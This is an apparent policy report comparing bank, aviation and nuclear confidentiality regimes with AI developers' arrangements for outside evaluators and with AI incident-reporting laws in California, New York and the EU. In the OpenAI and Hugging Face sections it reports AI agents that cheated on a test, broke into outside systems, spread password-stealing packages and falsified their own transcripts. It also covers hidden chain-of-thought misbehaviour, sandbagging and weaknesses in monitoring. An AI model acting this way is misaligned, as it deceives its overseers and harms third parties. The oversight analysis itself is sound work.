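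Under a test dating from 1974, the NRC had to show that release would probably make such information harder to get in future, or would substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. The U.S. Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992) describes how the courts applied that test to the reports. A trial judge accepted in 1986 that the NRC would find it harder to get them. A panel of the D.C. Circuit reversed that ruling and asked for evidence of exactly how the reports' quality would suffer. The trial judge ruled for the NRC again, and in 1991 a second panel found the evidence still fell short. The NRC's position was awkward because it had the power to demand this kind of information anyway.

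The full D.C. Circuit then reheard the case and sided with the NRC by seven votes to four in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1992). The majority kept the old test for information that the law requires a company to provide, but held that information given voluntarily is confidential if the provider would not customarily make it public. INPO's reports easily met the new test.

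The rule rests on the idea that people who don't have to cooperate may stop if the government publishes what they say. But it also meant that the NRC no longer had to prove this about INPO. The case is therefore strong authority for secrecy and weak evidence that secrecy works. (The distinction matters less since 2019, when the Supreme Court dropped the test of competitive harm for required information too.)

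The ruling gave companies a reason to volunteer information, because it protected what they volunteered more strongly than what an agency required them to submit. Before section 1828(x), by contrast, banks had a reason not to share legal advice with their examiners.

### Who receives the report, and can they punish?

| | ASRS | Danish law | INPO | US bank examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the information | NASA | The regulator, and investigators at Naviair for controllers | An industry body; NRC inspectors may read its evaluations | The regulator |
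| Can the regulator use it to punish? | No, except for accidents and crimes | No, with similar exceptions | Not under the NRC's policy | Yes |
| Risk of staying silent | Losing the waiver if the FAA finds out | A fine | NRC penalties, if the law required a report | Usually none, unless an examiner asked |
| What the public sees | Anonymous accounts | Anonymized annual reports | Utilities' own event reports, but not INPO's | Almost nothing |

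Denmark's regulator receives reports itself, so a separate recipient isn't essential if the law stops the regulator from using them to punish. A separate recipient such as NASA makes the protection more credible, because the FAA never receives reporters' names and so can't misuse them.

Like these schemes, bank examination is confidential, but it doesn't offer immunity. New Zealand's experience suggests that immunity may matter more than confidentiality. Aviation reports are mandatory there, and the authorities usually can't use them to prosecute. People who report can ask to have their identities removed, but GAIN Working Group E notes that they rarely do. However, people who fear exposure may not report at all. New Zealand's regulator believes many in aviation hesitate to report because the law still makes carelessness an offense.

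Under these schemes, people who stay silent and get caught also end up worse off than those who report, as they should according to the theory of self-reporting. Bank regulators could copy this without giving up their main powers. An examiner could require a bank to set aside money for bad loans it voluntarily disclosed, much as Naviair can retrain a controller, but promise not to fine the bank for making them.

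### Failures that the public can't see

Confidentiality can hide a pattern of failures from the people those failures endanger. In February 1990, NRC staff were drafting a public notice about badly adjusted relief valves at three plants, a fault that could disable a safety system. INPO sent the industry a confidential report on the valves before the notice was published, so the NRC dropped it. The NRC dropped about 12 notices for this reason over two years, and issued about 180. People living near the plants could still read each utility's report of its own events, but they would have had to work out for themselves that the same kind of valve was failing elsewhere. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices even when INPO had already warned the industry. INPO's criticisms of the Peach Bottom plant were also unavailable to the people who lived near it.

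The usual defense of confidentiality is that the public loses nothing, because the agency would not otherwise have had the information. *Establishment of 'Just Culture' Principles in ATM Safety Data Reporting and Assessment*, a European guide for air traffic managers, uses this argument to defend a 1996 American law that protects safety information volunteered to the FAA. The argument is convincing for a pilot's unnoticed mistake. It is weaker for nuclear plants, because the NRC could demand the facts, and it doesn't justify withholding a warning that the NRC's own staff had drafted.

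American judges have also disagreed about whether people suing over a plane crash can see an airline's confidential safety reports. The guide describes two cases from the 1990s. One judge protected the reports in a case over a crash in Colombia, and another ordered their release in a case over a crash in North Carolina.

Publishing reports without names, as NASA does, is a reasonable compromise. Anyone can search the database and find that many crews make the same mistake, but they can't tell whether one airline keeps making it. Anonymity works in aviation because many pilots fly similar aircraft on similar routes. But only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so readers could often guess which one had filed an anonymous report.

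## What have AI developers let outside evaluators see and publish?

AI developers have let outside evaluators see much more since 2025, but they can still cut confidential details from what the evaluators publish. In August 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, let outsiders read an unredacted risk report and ask its staff questions. By October 2026 it had given six outsiders desks, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment team. Anthropic made both agreements voluntarily.

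Most of the public record concerns METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models and publishes assessments of their risks. Earlier outside evaluators mostly tested the model itself. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given outside groups early versions of its models and let them apply their own methods. But testing a model doesn't show how the company trained it or what went wrong along the way, so evaluators also started to ask for documents and interviews.

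### An unredacted draft

In a 2025 report, Anthropic argued that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. On August 20 the company gave a small team at METR a draft showing the full text and the planned redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), published ten weeks later, agreed that the risk was low and set out the terms of the work.

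METR also received a critique of the report by one of Anthropic's internal teams, samples from earlier tests of the models' behavior, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not reached a more dangerous level of autonomy. It could question staff in a shared chat channel. Anthropic even let it talk to Apollo Research, another evaluator, about what Apollo had seen in an early version of Opus 4. (Legal advice would have been a different matter, since showing it to METR would usually waive the privilege.)

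Anthropic could review METR's text before publication under a nondisclosure agreement, but it changed nothing. The two sides informally understood that the review was to catch leaks, not to approve conclusions. That understanding worked in this case, but it would be weak protection if the conclusions were damaging.

Anthropic also asked METR to judge publicly whether the redactions in Anthropic's own report were justified. This is useful because readers who can't see the redacted passages can get the opinion of someone who has seen them. METR thought the redactions were justified. They covered matters such as how Anthropic filters its training data, and METR agreed that publishing these details could help competitors. METR did persuade Anthropic to summarize some of the redacted evidence on how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model.

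An earlier version of METR's review raised 23 issues, 6 of them significant, and the published version raised 12, 3 of them significant. The drop in numbers resembles the editing of PwC's report for Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi, except that Anthropic changed its own report to address many of the objections, and METR says the company's review did not change METR's conclusions or tone. Readers have to take METR's word for that, although METR did volunteer the numbers.

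METR was more open the next time. In May 2026 it found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR published both this review and the original, with an appendix on the differences between them. A regulator reading PwC's work in 2008 would have learned a lot from a similar appendix.

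### Getting it in writing

Early in the 2025 review, METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm or deny in writing, with a short explanation for each. One assumption was that no training had quietly weakened a dangerous capability, and another was that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly on tests. METR had used a similar list with OpenAI when it evaluated GPT-5.

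The list also included a catch-all statement that Anthropic had shared with METR everything it knew of that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's autonomous abilities might be. This is a small, private version of Britain's duty of openness, and a company that signs it can't later excuse withholding such information by saying that nobody asked for it. But a false answer would usually be for the company and METR to resolve between themselves.

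To check the answers, METR asked Anthropic to let employees read them, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also asked to interview employees who had not read them, to see whether their accounts matched. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account did not differ substantially from the company's, but a single interview provides very little evidence that the answers were accurate.

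METR asked Anthropic whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If a developer penalizes a model for writing about misbehavior, the model may learn to stop writing about it while still misbehaving. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details in a follow-up, the company looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. It later published more on the subject in the documentation for another model.

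This is probably the clearest public example of a developer giving an evaluator bad news under a contract. Nobody could have fined Anthropic for failing to correct its first answer, but it made the correction only after METR asked a second time. The first answer seems to have been wrong because nobody had checked properly, much as at Standard Chartered, and a stronger promise of secrecy would not have fixed that.

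METR could not publish the checklist answers, but it could describe this episode. It also advised Anthropic to put more effort into recording incidents and sharing the records with reviewers. Without such records, a company's statement that it has found no worrying incidents is weak evidence that none occurred.

### Private reports for four companies

In early 2026 METR assessed four AI companies together. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly its models were improving.

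METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR wrote a public report within those limits. METR intends to repeat the exercise periodically, not just when a company releases a model. That is sensible, because a company can use a powerful model internally long before the public hears of it.

The private report resembles a bank's report of examination, except that bank examiners can order the bank to fix what they find, while METR can only recommend fixes. The approval rule is stricter than an ordinary redaction right because a fact stays secret until the company approves its release, whereas under a redaction right the company has to object to keep it secret.

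Despite the rule, the public report documented dozens of incidents in which AI agents misbehaved, across all the major companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Outsiders can't tell how many more METR saw but could not mention.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step direction) were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate how the agents had behaved. Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

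OpenAI set tight limits:

- **Dates.** The investigators looked almost entirely at July 7 to 13, the period that OpenAI defined as the incident.
- **Questions.** They had a list of seven, about the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration. They could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or OpenAI's own investigation and repairs.
- **Time.** OpenAI planned for two days on its premises. The investigators ended up with six.
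- **Material.** They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, with raw reasoning, and talked to OpenAI staff. They could not use the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.
- **Publication.** OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR stated that, except where its report noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing else that was important to its conclusions.

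OpenAI deserves credit for the extra days. The data it first supplied had gaps that affected early versions of the report, and it invited the investigators back twice to see more and run further experiments when it could have let a weaker report go out.

The fixed dates are harder to defend. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as the report, notes that OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and that they went on compromising OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13. OpenAI disclosed this itself in a presentation at a security conference that August, but it chose which of these events an outsider could check, like a bank that picks its own sample of loan files.

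The limits also make it easy to think, wrongly, that the investigators vouched for OpenAI's own account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI published its 37 pages on the same day as the investigators' 91. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the work of METR and Redwood informed its analysis. But the investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out, and their agreement did not cover checking its claims.

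With so little time, the investigators used AI to read most of the transcripts. They relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident and accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The investigators caught one case in which the AI described a plainly deceptive act too mildly. METR took no payment, but OpenAI provided the model use for free, worth about $400,000 at list prices. An investigator who depends on the company for access, data and analytical tools has few independent ways to notice that something is missing.

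Greenblatt thanked OpenAI and called the arrangement an excellent precedent. It was better than having only the company's version. But shortly after the break-in became public, METR had called for investigations into what motives drove such behavior and how those motives arose in training. The agreement let METR study the motives but largely kept it from studying how they arose. An evaluator with no legal powers must accept the terms offered or get nothing, so METR's decision to accept was reasonable.

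In a separate three-week project that summer, METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its models and reported some weaknesses. OpenAI told METR that it had fixed those affecting the system in use, but METR had not evaluated that claim. The OCC treats checking such fixes as part of an examination, but a private evaluator can check them only if its contract provides for it or the company invites it back.

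### Desks at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It describes a problem that bank supervision also has. Anthropic wants to be accountable to the public but can't publish everything, because some information could help malicious people or competitors. So it lets evaluators see the information and report their conclusions.

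Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its internal AI tools and supplied them with equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can require redactions, which it describes as narrow. It is also working with Accenture, a consulting firm, and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, but its other evaluators get less access and weaker publication rights than METR.

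This kind of access makes an evaluator less dependent on the company's candor. In 2025 METR had to think of a question, send it and wait. An evaluator with an Anthropic laptop can come across a worrying record that nobody thought to mention, or notice at lunch that people are anxious about a training run. But six people can look at only a small part of a large company, and they still need staff to explain what they find.

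EconoTimes also quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, who cautions that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Embedded evaluators' work is hard to repeat. If METR bases a finding on Anthropic's internal records, no other evaluator can check it unless Anthropic lets them in too.

### When the company redacts most of the evidence

Three weeks after the announcement, METR published two assessments based on extensive access to Anthropic's non-public data. In both cases, Anthropic had a broad right to redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used this right and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

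METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the confidential information.

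The second assessment contains a disagreement that Anthropic might have preferred to keep private. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. So Anthropic could remove a great deal of evidence and still leave an unwelcome conclusion in place. By contrast, Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi got PwC to reverse its conclusion, and the regulators who read the result had no sign that anything was missing.

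Readers can infer less from a redaction notice when companies often redact for innocent reasons. Suppose evaluators publish 100 reports, and in 10 of them the company has removed important evidence because it was embarrassing. If companies remove important evidence for innocent reasons from only 9 of the other 90, about half the reports with a notice (10 of 19) are missing evidence because it was embarrassing. If companies also remove important evidence from all 100 to protect trade secrets, every report carries a notice, and that share falls to 1 in 10.

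Research speed is probably close to the second case, because the facts that would show how dangerous the pace is would also help a competitor. Readers then have to rely on METR's conclusion, much as investors rely on an auditor's opinion without seeing the workpapers. Relying on it is less comfortable because METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and another expert might have chosen a different one.

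### OpenAI's four assessors

In mid-November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that it had signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessor to delay publication.

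With four assessors, one organization's blind spot or friendly relations are less likely to decide the result. But Anthropic's terms give METR's team a broader view of the company, and a narrow scope can keep an honest assessor from seeing the worst problem, as the Hugging Face dates did. Delays also matter more in AI than in banking. A finding about a bad loan book is still useful six months later, but by then an AI company may have replaced the model that was assessed.

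| Agreement | What evaluators could see | Time | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk report, 2025 | Unredacted drafts, internal evidence, written answers, one staff interview | Ten weeks | Anthropic reviewed the text first and changed nothing |
| Four companies, early 2026 | Strongest internal models with raw reasoning, other non-public information | One round, meant to be repeated | Each company approved the non-public facts that METR could disclose |
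| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts and some staff, but not the main model | Six days on site | OpenAI could redact |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Internal tools and systems, much as Anthropic's own risk team sees them | Ongoing | No veto, but Anthropic can redact |
| Four assessors at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Whatever falls within each agreed scope | A first phase | OpenAI can redact and ask for delays |

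The shorter agreements ended when the work did, so Anthropic could stop working with an evaluator by not inviting them back. Ongoing access is better in this respect, because Anthropic would have to take a visible step to end it, and people would ask why.

### Is METR like a bank supervisor?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised this access in September 2026, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei wanted every leading AI company to embed outside evaluators who would verify its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its models and its training methods. The essay said the idea had "precedent in the banking industry", where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. (Lawmakers and companies have since discussed making embedded evaluators a legal requirement.)

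In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published a month before Anthropic announced its terms, SE Gyges (2026) answered with a flat no and made four main objections.

The criticism SE Gyges considers most serious is that METR isn't independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with ties that close might have to step aside from an audit. The criticism is fair, and METR could partly answer it by having someone outside its circle review its conflicts of interest, as SE Gyges suggests. Friendships can influence bank examiners too, as the leak to Goldman Sachs showed, but that leak was a crime.

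The second objection is about money. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which can be worth a great deal. SE Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding, through a RAND Corporation program, to a grantmaker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, but admits having no proof that the grantmaker meant the money for METR. The OCC also gets most of its budget from fees paid by the banks it oversees. But those fees are compulsory, so a national bank can't withhold them because it disliked an examination.

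Third, METR has about 35 employees, while the OCC has more than 2,500 examiners. Anthropic has thousands of employees, and SE Gyges argues that so few evaluators could not even record what it does, let alone check it. A small staff matters less if the evaluators concentrate on a few questions, as METR did with research speed, but then nobody is examining the rest.

SE Gyges lists Anthropic's ability to end METR's access whenever it likes as the last of four points and treats it as the least important. For candor, it is probably the most important. METR's independence affects what it is willing to write, but doesn't give it the power to make Anthropic disclose anything. A bank that hides a document from an examiner risks a fine or prosecution, and it can't end the examination. If Anthropic hid a document from METR and METR found out, METR's strongest response would be to say so publicly. That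 could hurt a company that advertises its openness, but it would do much less harm to one that doesn't.

METR's record is evidence against the claim that it is too friendly with AI developers to criticize them. In May it found Anthropic's February report inadequate, and in November it disputed the company's view of its own warning threshold. But both criticisms concerned an argument or a threshold. Neither accused the company of hiding something, and nobody has yet seen what happens when an embedded evaluator finds a concealed disaster.

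The comparison with banking can also make bank supervisors look more effective than they were. OCC examiners stationed at JPMorgan had every legal power they needed and still learned about the London Whale from the newspapers. If they had criticized the bank's controls beforehand, the public would not have found out, whereas METR can publish its disagreements with developers while they still matter.

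### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also learn from conversations with employees, and a dispute at OpenAI shows how risky those can be for the employees. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), the company said they had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" and that its investigation had uncovered a pattern of misconduct.

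The researchers replied in a public letter on October 8 that their jobs had included working with outside safety organizations and trying to ensure that AI models could still be monitored. The next day OpenAI called their conduct a significant breach of trust. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns, but did not publicly describe what they had done or what information was involved.

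EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) reports, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI's security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI considered the app unapproved but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt had been one of the three Hugging Face investigators, working under contract to METR. OpenAI has not publicly said that the chats concerned that investigation, or that METR received anything it shouldn't have.

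Both accounts could be largely true. The researchers may have had permission to work with outsiders but shared more than they were allowed to, or used a channel that the company couldn't audit. A company that gives evaluators access has a legitimate interest in knowing what information leaves the company, and it can't know this if messages delete themselves. But outsiders can't judge whether dismissal was proportionate without knowing what the researchers shared.

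Whoever was right, an OpenAI engineer who is talking to an assessor and remembers a problem outside the agreed scope now has a good reason to keep quiet. The head of lending at the imaginary bank is in much the same position but has more protection, because federal law forbids an insured bank from firing an employee for telling a federal regulator about a possible violation of the law. An employee who tells a private assessor the same thing is protected only if the contract or a more general whistleblower law covers it.

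Companies could reduce the problem by telling employees in writing which evaluators they may talk to, about what, and through which channel. Anthropic's open call for interview volunteers in 2025 did part of this, because volunteers knew the company had approved the conversation. Anthropic could also promise not to punish an employee who in good faith tells an approved evaluator something outside the agreed scope, as long as the evaluator keeps it confidential. Such a promise would do the company little harm if the evaluator can keep secrets.

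### Can evaluators keep secrets?

METR has six levels of confidentiality, ranging from public information to information that only a few named people can see. According to its description of the strictest level, which was current in February 2026, METR invents an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", when a company gives it access to an unreleased model. Staff use the codename even among colleagues who know which company it is. Only the researchers on that evaluation can see what the model writes. New employees practice deflecting awkward questions in mock conversations.

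Some of the rules cover less obvious leaks. A meeting title on a room-booking screen or a bet on a forecasting website can reveal a client. If METR truthfully says it does not have access to some model, people will infer that it does have access the next time it declines to answer such a question.

The rules also bar METR's staff from commenting publicly on a company on the basis of non-public information, and METR asks them to avoid sweeping statements about companies outside its official publications. A researcher alarmed by something in a company's files therefore can't hint at it in an interview, so a lack of public alarm from METR's staff doesn't mean they have no concerns. Bank examiners work under the same restraint, but they can report their concerns to an agency with the power to act on them.

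METR restricts which devices and programs can reach its systems and watches for unusual logins. It runs security tests and audits at least once a year, and outside experts advise it on its defenses. It has a SOC 2 Type I certificate, meaning an auditor examined the design of its controls at one point in time. A Type II certificate would be better evidence, because the auditor would also test whether the controls worked over a period of months.

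METR logs and reviews each slip and near miss, but its description of the rules gives no examples or numbers. Companies deciding what to confide would learn more from an anonymized version of that log than from a list of controls, since the OCC also had controls and an intruder still read its email for about 21 months.

An evaluator's best protection is probably to keep as little confidential material as possible. The six METR staff at Anthropic use the company's equipment, so much of what they read can stay on Anthropic's systems, just as bank examiners now read penetration tests on a bank's own laptops. In both cases, the drawback is that the company may be able to see which files the reviewers open. METR could also be left without copies of the evidence for its conclusions if Anthropic ended the arrangement.

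## What must AI developers tell governments, and who else can see it?

AI developers must report certain safety incidents to California and the European Union, and New York will require the same from January 1, 2027. The largest developers must also submit some of their own risk assessments. These duties are much narrower than a bank's. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no American AI law clearly required the company to report the break-in. No government body regularly examines AI developers the way the OCC examines national banks, although several recent proposals would create one.

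### California's short and plain statement

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models", models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* gives the deadline as 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger.

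Four kinds of event count:

- someone tampers with or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result
- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers an injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe (deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count)

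A foreign government could therefore steal an unreleased model without triggering a report, as long as nobody got hurt.

California's SB 53 requires an incident report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that nothing in SB 53 lets the office require a follow-up report or a technical investigation. Bank examiners, by contrast, can insist on a better answer when a bank gives them a vague one.

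Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also send the office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They do this every three months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, though they can set another reasonable schedule. The duty covers only the assessments a developer chooses to make, so, as LawAI notes, a developer can limit what the state learns by investigating less. Bank examiners pick their own sample, so a bank can't limit an examination this way.

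SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, according to the law firm ZwillGen. A wrong statement isn't a violation if the developer made it reasonably and in good faith. The ban doesn't seem to depend on who hears the statement, so a developer that misled METR about a catastrophic risk might violate it. If so, the law gives private evaluators a little of the legal backing that their contracts lack.

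But the penalty is small. The attorney general can seek at most $1 million per violation, and only from a large developer. In the earlier invented example, a flaw costs $10 million to fix and an overseer finds one hidden flaw in five. A $1 million penalty brings the average cost of hiding the flaw to 0.2 × ($10 million + $1 million), or $2.2 million. Disclosing it costs at least $10 million, so a developer that cared only about money would not disclose it.

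### Who can read the Californian reports?

Incident reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so reporters can't use it to get them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the attorney general and the emergency office may share the reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and "appropriate" state agencies. The two offices aren't allowed to warn other developers exposed to the same failure, according to LawAI, and the law doesn't authorize them to share the internal-use summaries. The public gets only an annual report that combines the incidents.

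An exemption from records requests doesn't stop a court from ordering disclosure. California has a general privilege for information that officials receive in confidence, but a judge weighs it against the litigant's need, much as with the bank examination privilege. The California privilege would also protect only the state's copy. A bank's copy of its examination report belongs to the regulator, while a developer's copy of its incident report is an ordinary company document that a plaintiff can demand in discovery. The developer may also publish its report, which a bank may not do.

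SB 53 has no equivalent of section 1828(x), the provision that lets a bank show its lawyers' advice to examiners without waiving privilege. A developer that attached its lawyer's analysis of an incident would probably lose the privilege, so it has good reason to send only the short statement.

### New York's AI office and its bank examiners

New York's RAISE Act closely resembles SB 53 because Governor Kathy Hochul made that a condition of signing it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and that the law gives rulemaking power to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The department, which fined Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi, also examines the state's banks.

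Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* shows that New York's incident reports must contain the same four items as California's. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. The office will also run a second reporting channel, like California's, for summaries of internal-use assessments. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Braidwood (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that lawmakers dropped the third-party audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts. Both would have helped the office check what developers told it.

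If an unaffiliated company has modified a developer's model, the developer's report can describe the limits of what it knows, according to the governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). This provision makes early reporting easier. Standard Chartered waited four months to report an error partly because it wanted to finish a wider review first.

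The department's strict secrecy rule for banks does not apply to AI developers. Section 36 of New York's Banking Law, which covers banks and other financial firms it lists, makes examination reports confidential and shields them from subpoenas, unless the head of the department decides that publication would serve justice and the public. Developers can rely on a narrower protection in New York's freedom of information law, which exempts trade secrets and commercial information whose release would substantially injure a company's competitive position. This exemption doesn't apply to subpoenas.

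The location may still matter in practice. Officials who work beside bank examiners know how to handle a company's secrets, and they can use rules to ask for more detail than the statute's four items. But they probably can't use a rule to keep those details out of court, since the legislature itself had to do that for banks.

### Europe's larger fines

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. They must do so "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, which adds that the Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

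The Commission also approved a Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. It sets firmer deadlines for a first report:

- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm

Signatories must also give the AI Office a detailed report on each model's risks around the time they release it in Europe. This gives the regulator far more information than a Californian summary. Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn’t Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, so it must show that it complies in some other way.

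Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, including for giving incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $300 million, the same amount that losing its clean opinion would have cost the audited company in the invented example. Disclosing would again be worthwhile if the chance of a leak is below 26%. That assumes the Commission would impose the maximum fine for one hidden flaw, which seems unlikely.

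EU law requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and lets it share information with foreign regulators only under a confidentiality agreement. The Commission can refuse a request for a document if releasing it would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favors release. The American exemption for bank examination reports has no public-interest exception.

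| | California | New York (from January 2027) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Internal risk assessments | Quarterly summaries of any that a large developer makes | Summaries, as in California | A full report on each released model, under the Code |
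| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more |
| Public-records requests | Exempt | Exempt if release would cause competitive injury | The Commission can refuse, subject to the public interest |

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

The Hugging Face break-in was serious but injured nobody, so it tests these definitions. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines three state laws, including Illinois's SB 315, that all define a critical safety incident the same way. Three of the definition's four categories require physical harm or enormous damage, so the break-in could qualify only under the fourth, deception by the model.

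The deception counted only if it was aimed at OpenAI, happened outside a test designed to elicit it, and demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents had got around OpenAI's restrictions, but Arnold and Llerena could not tell from public reports in July whether the agents had tried to hide it. OpenAI later disclosed that some agents had falsified their own transcripts, which strengthens the case that they deceived OpenAI. The second condition was arguably met too, because the test was meant to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The third is much harder to satisfy, because a single break-in with limited damage is far less serious than mass casualties.

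Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often can't judge an incident's significance without investigating it, and that one purpose of a report is to prompt that investigation. A developer that would rather not report an incident can honestly say it isn't sure the incident is significant.

Europe's definition has a different gap because lawmakers wrote it for finished AI systems. The only relevant category was "serious harm to property", which seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they don't bind companies or courts. The Act also applies to models on the EU market, but the main model involved was internal. LawAI argues that the duty still applied because the incident also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9, while the incident was under way.

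OpenAI did report the break-in to the AI Office. It did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes another OpenAI report, about agents that had taken over a German wiki. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the regulator, had discovered that incident.

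An outsider had noticed the damage in both cases OpenAI is known to have reported. Hugging Face announced the breach five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible. So there is no public example yet of an incident that would have stayed hidden without the European reporting duty. OpenAI may have filed other reports that only the Commission has seen.

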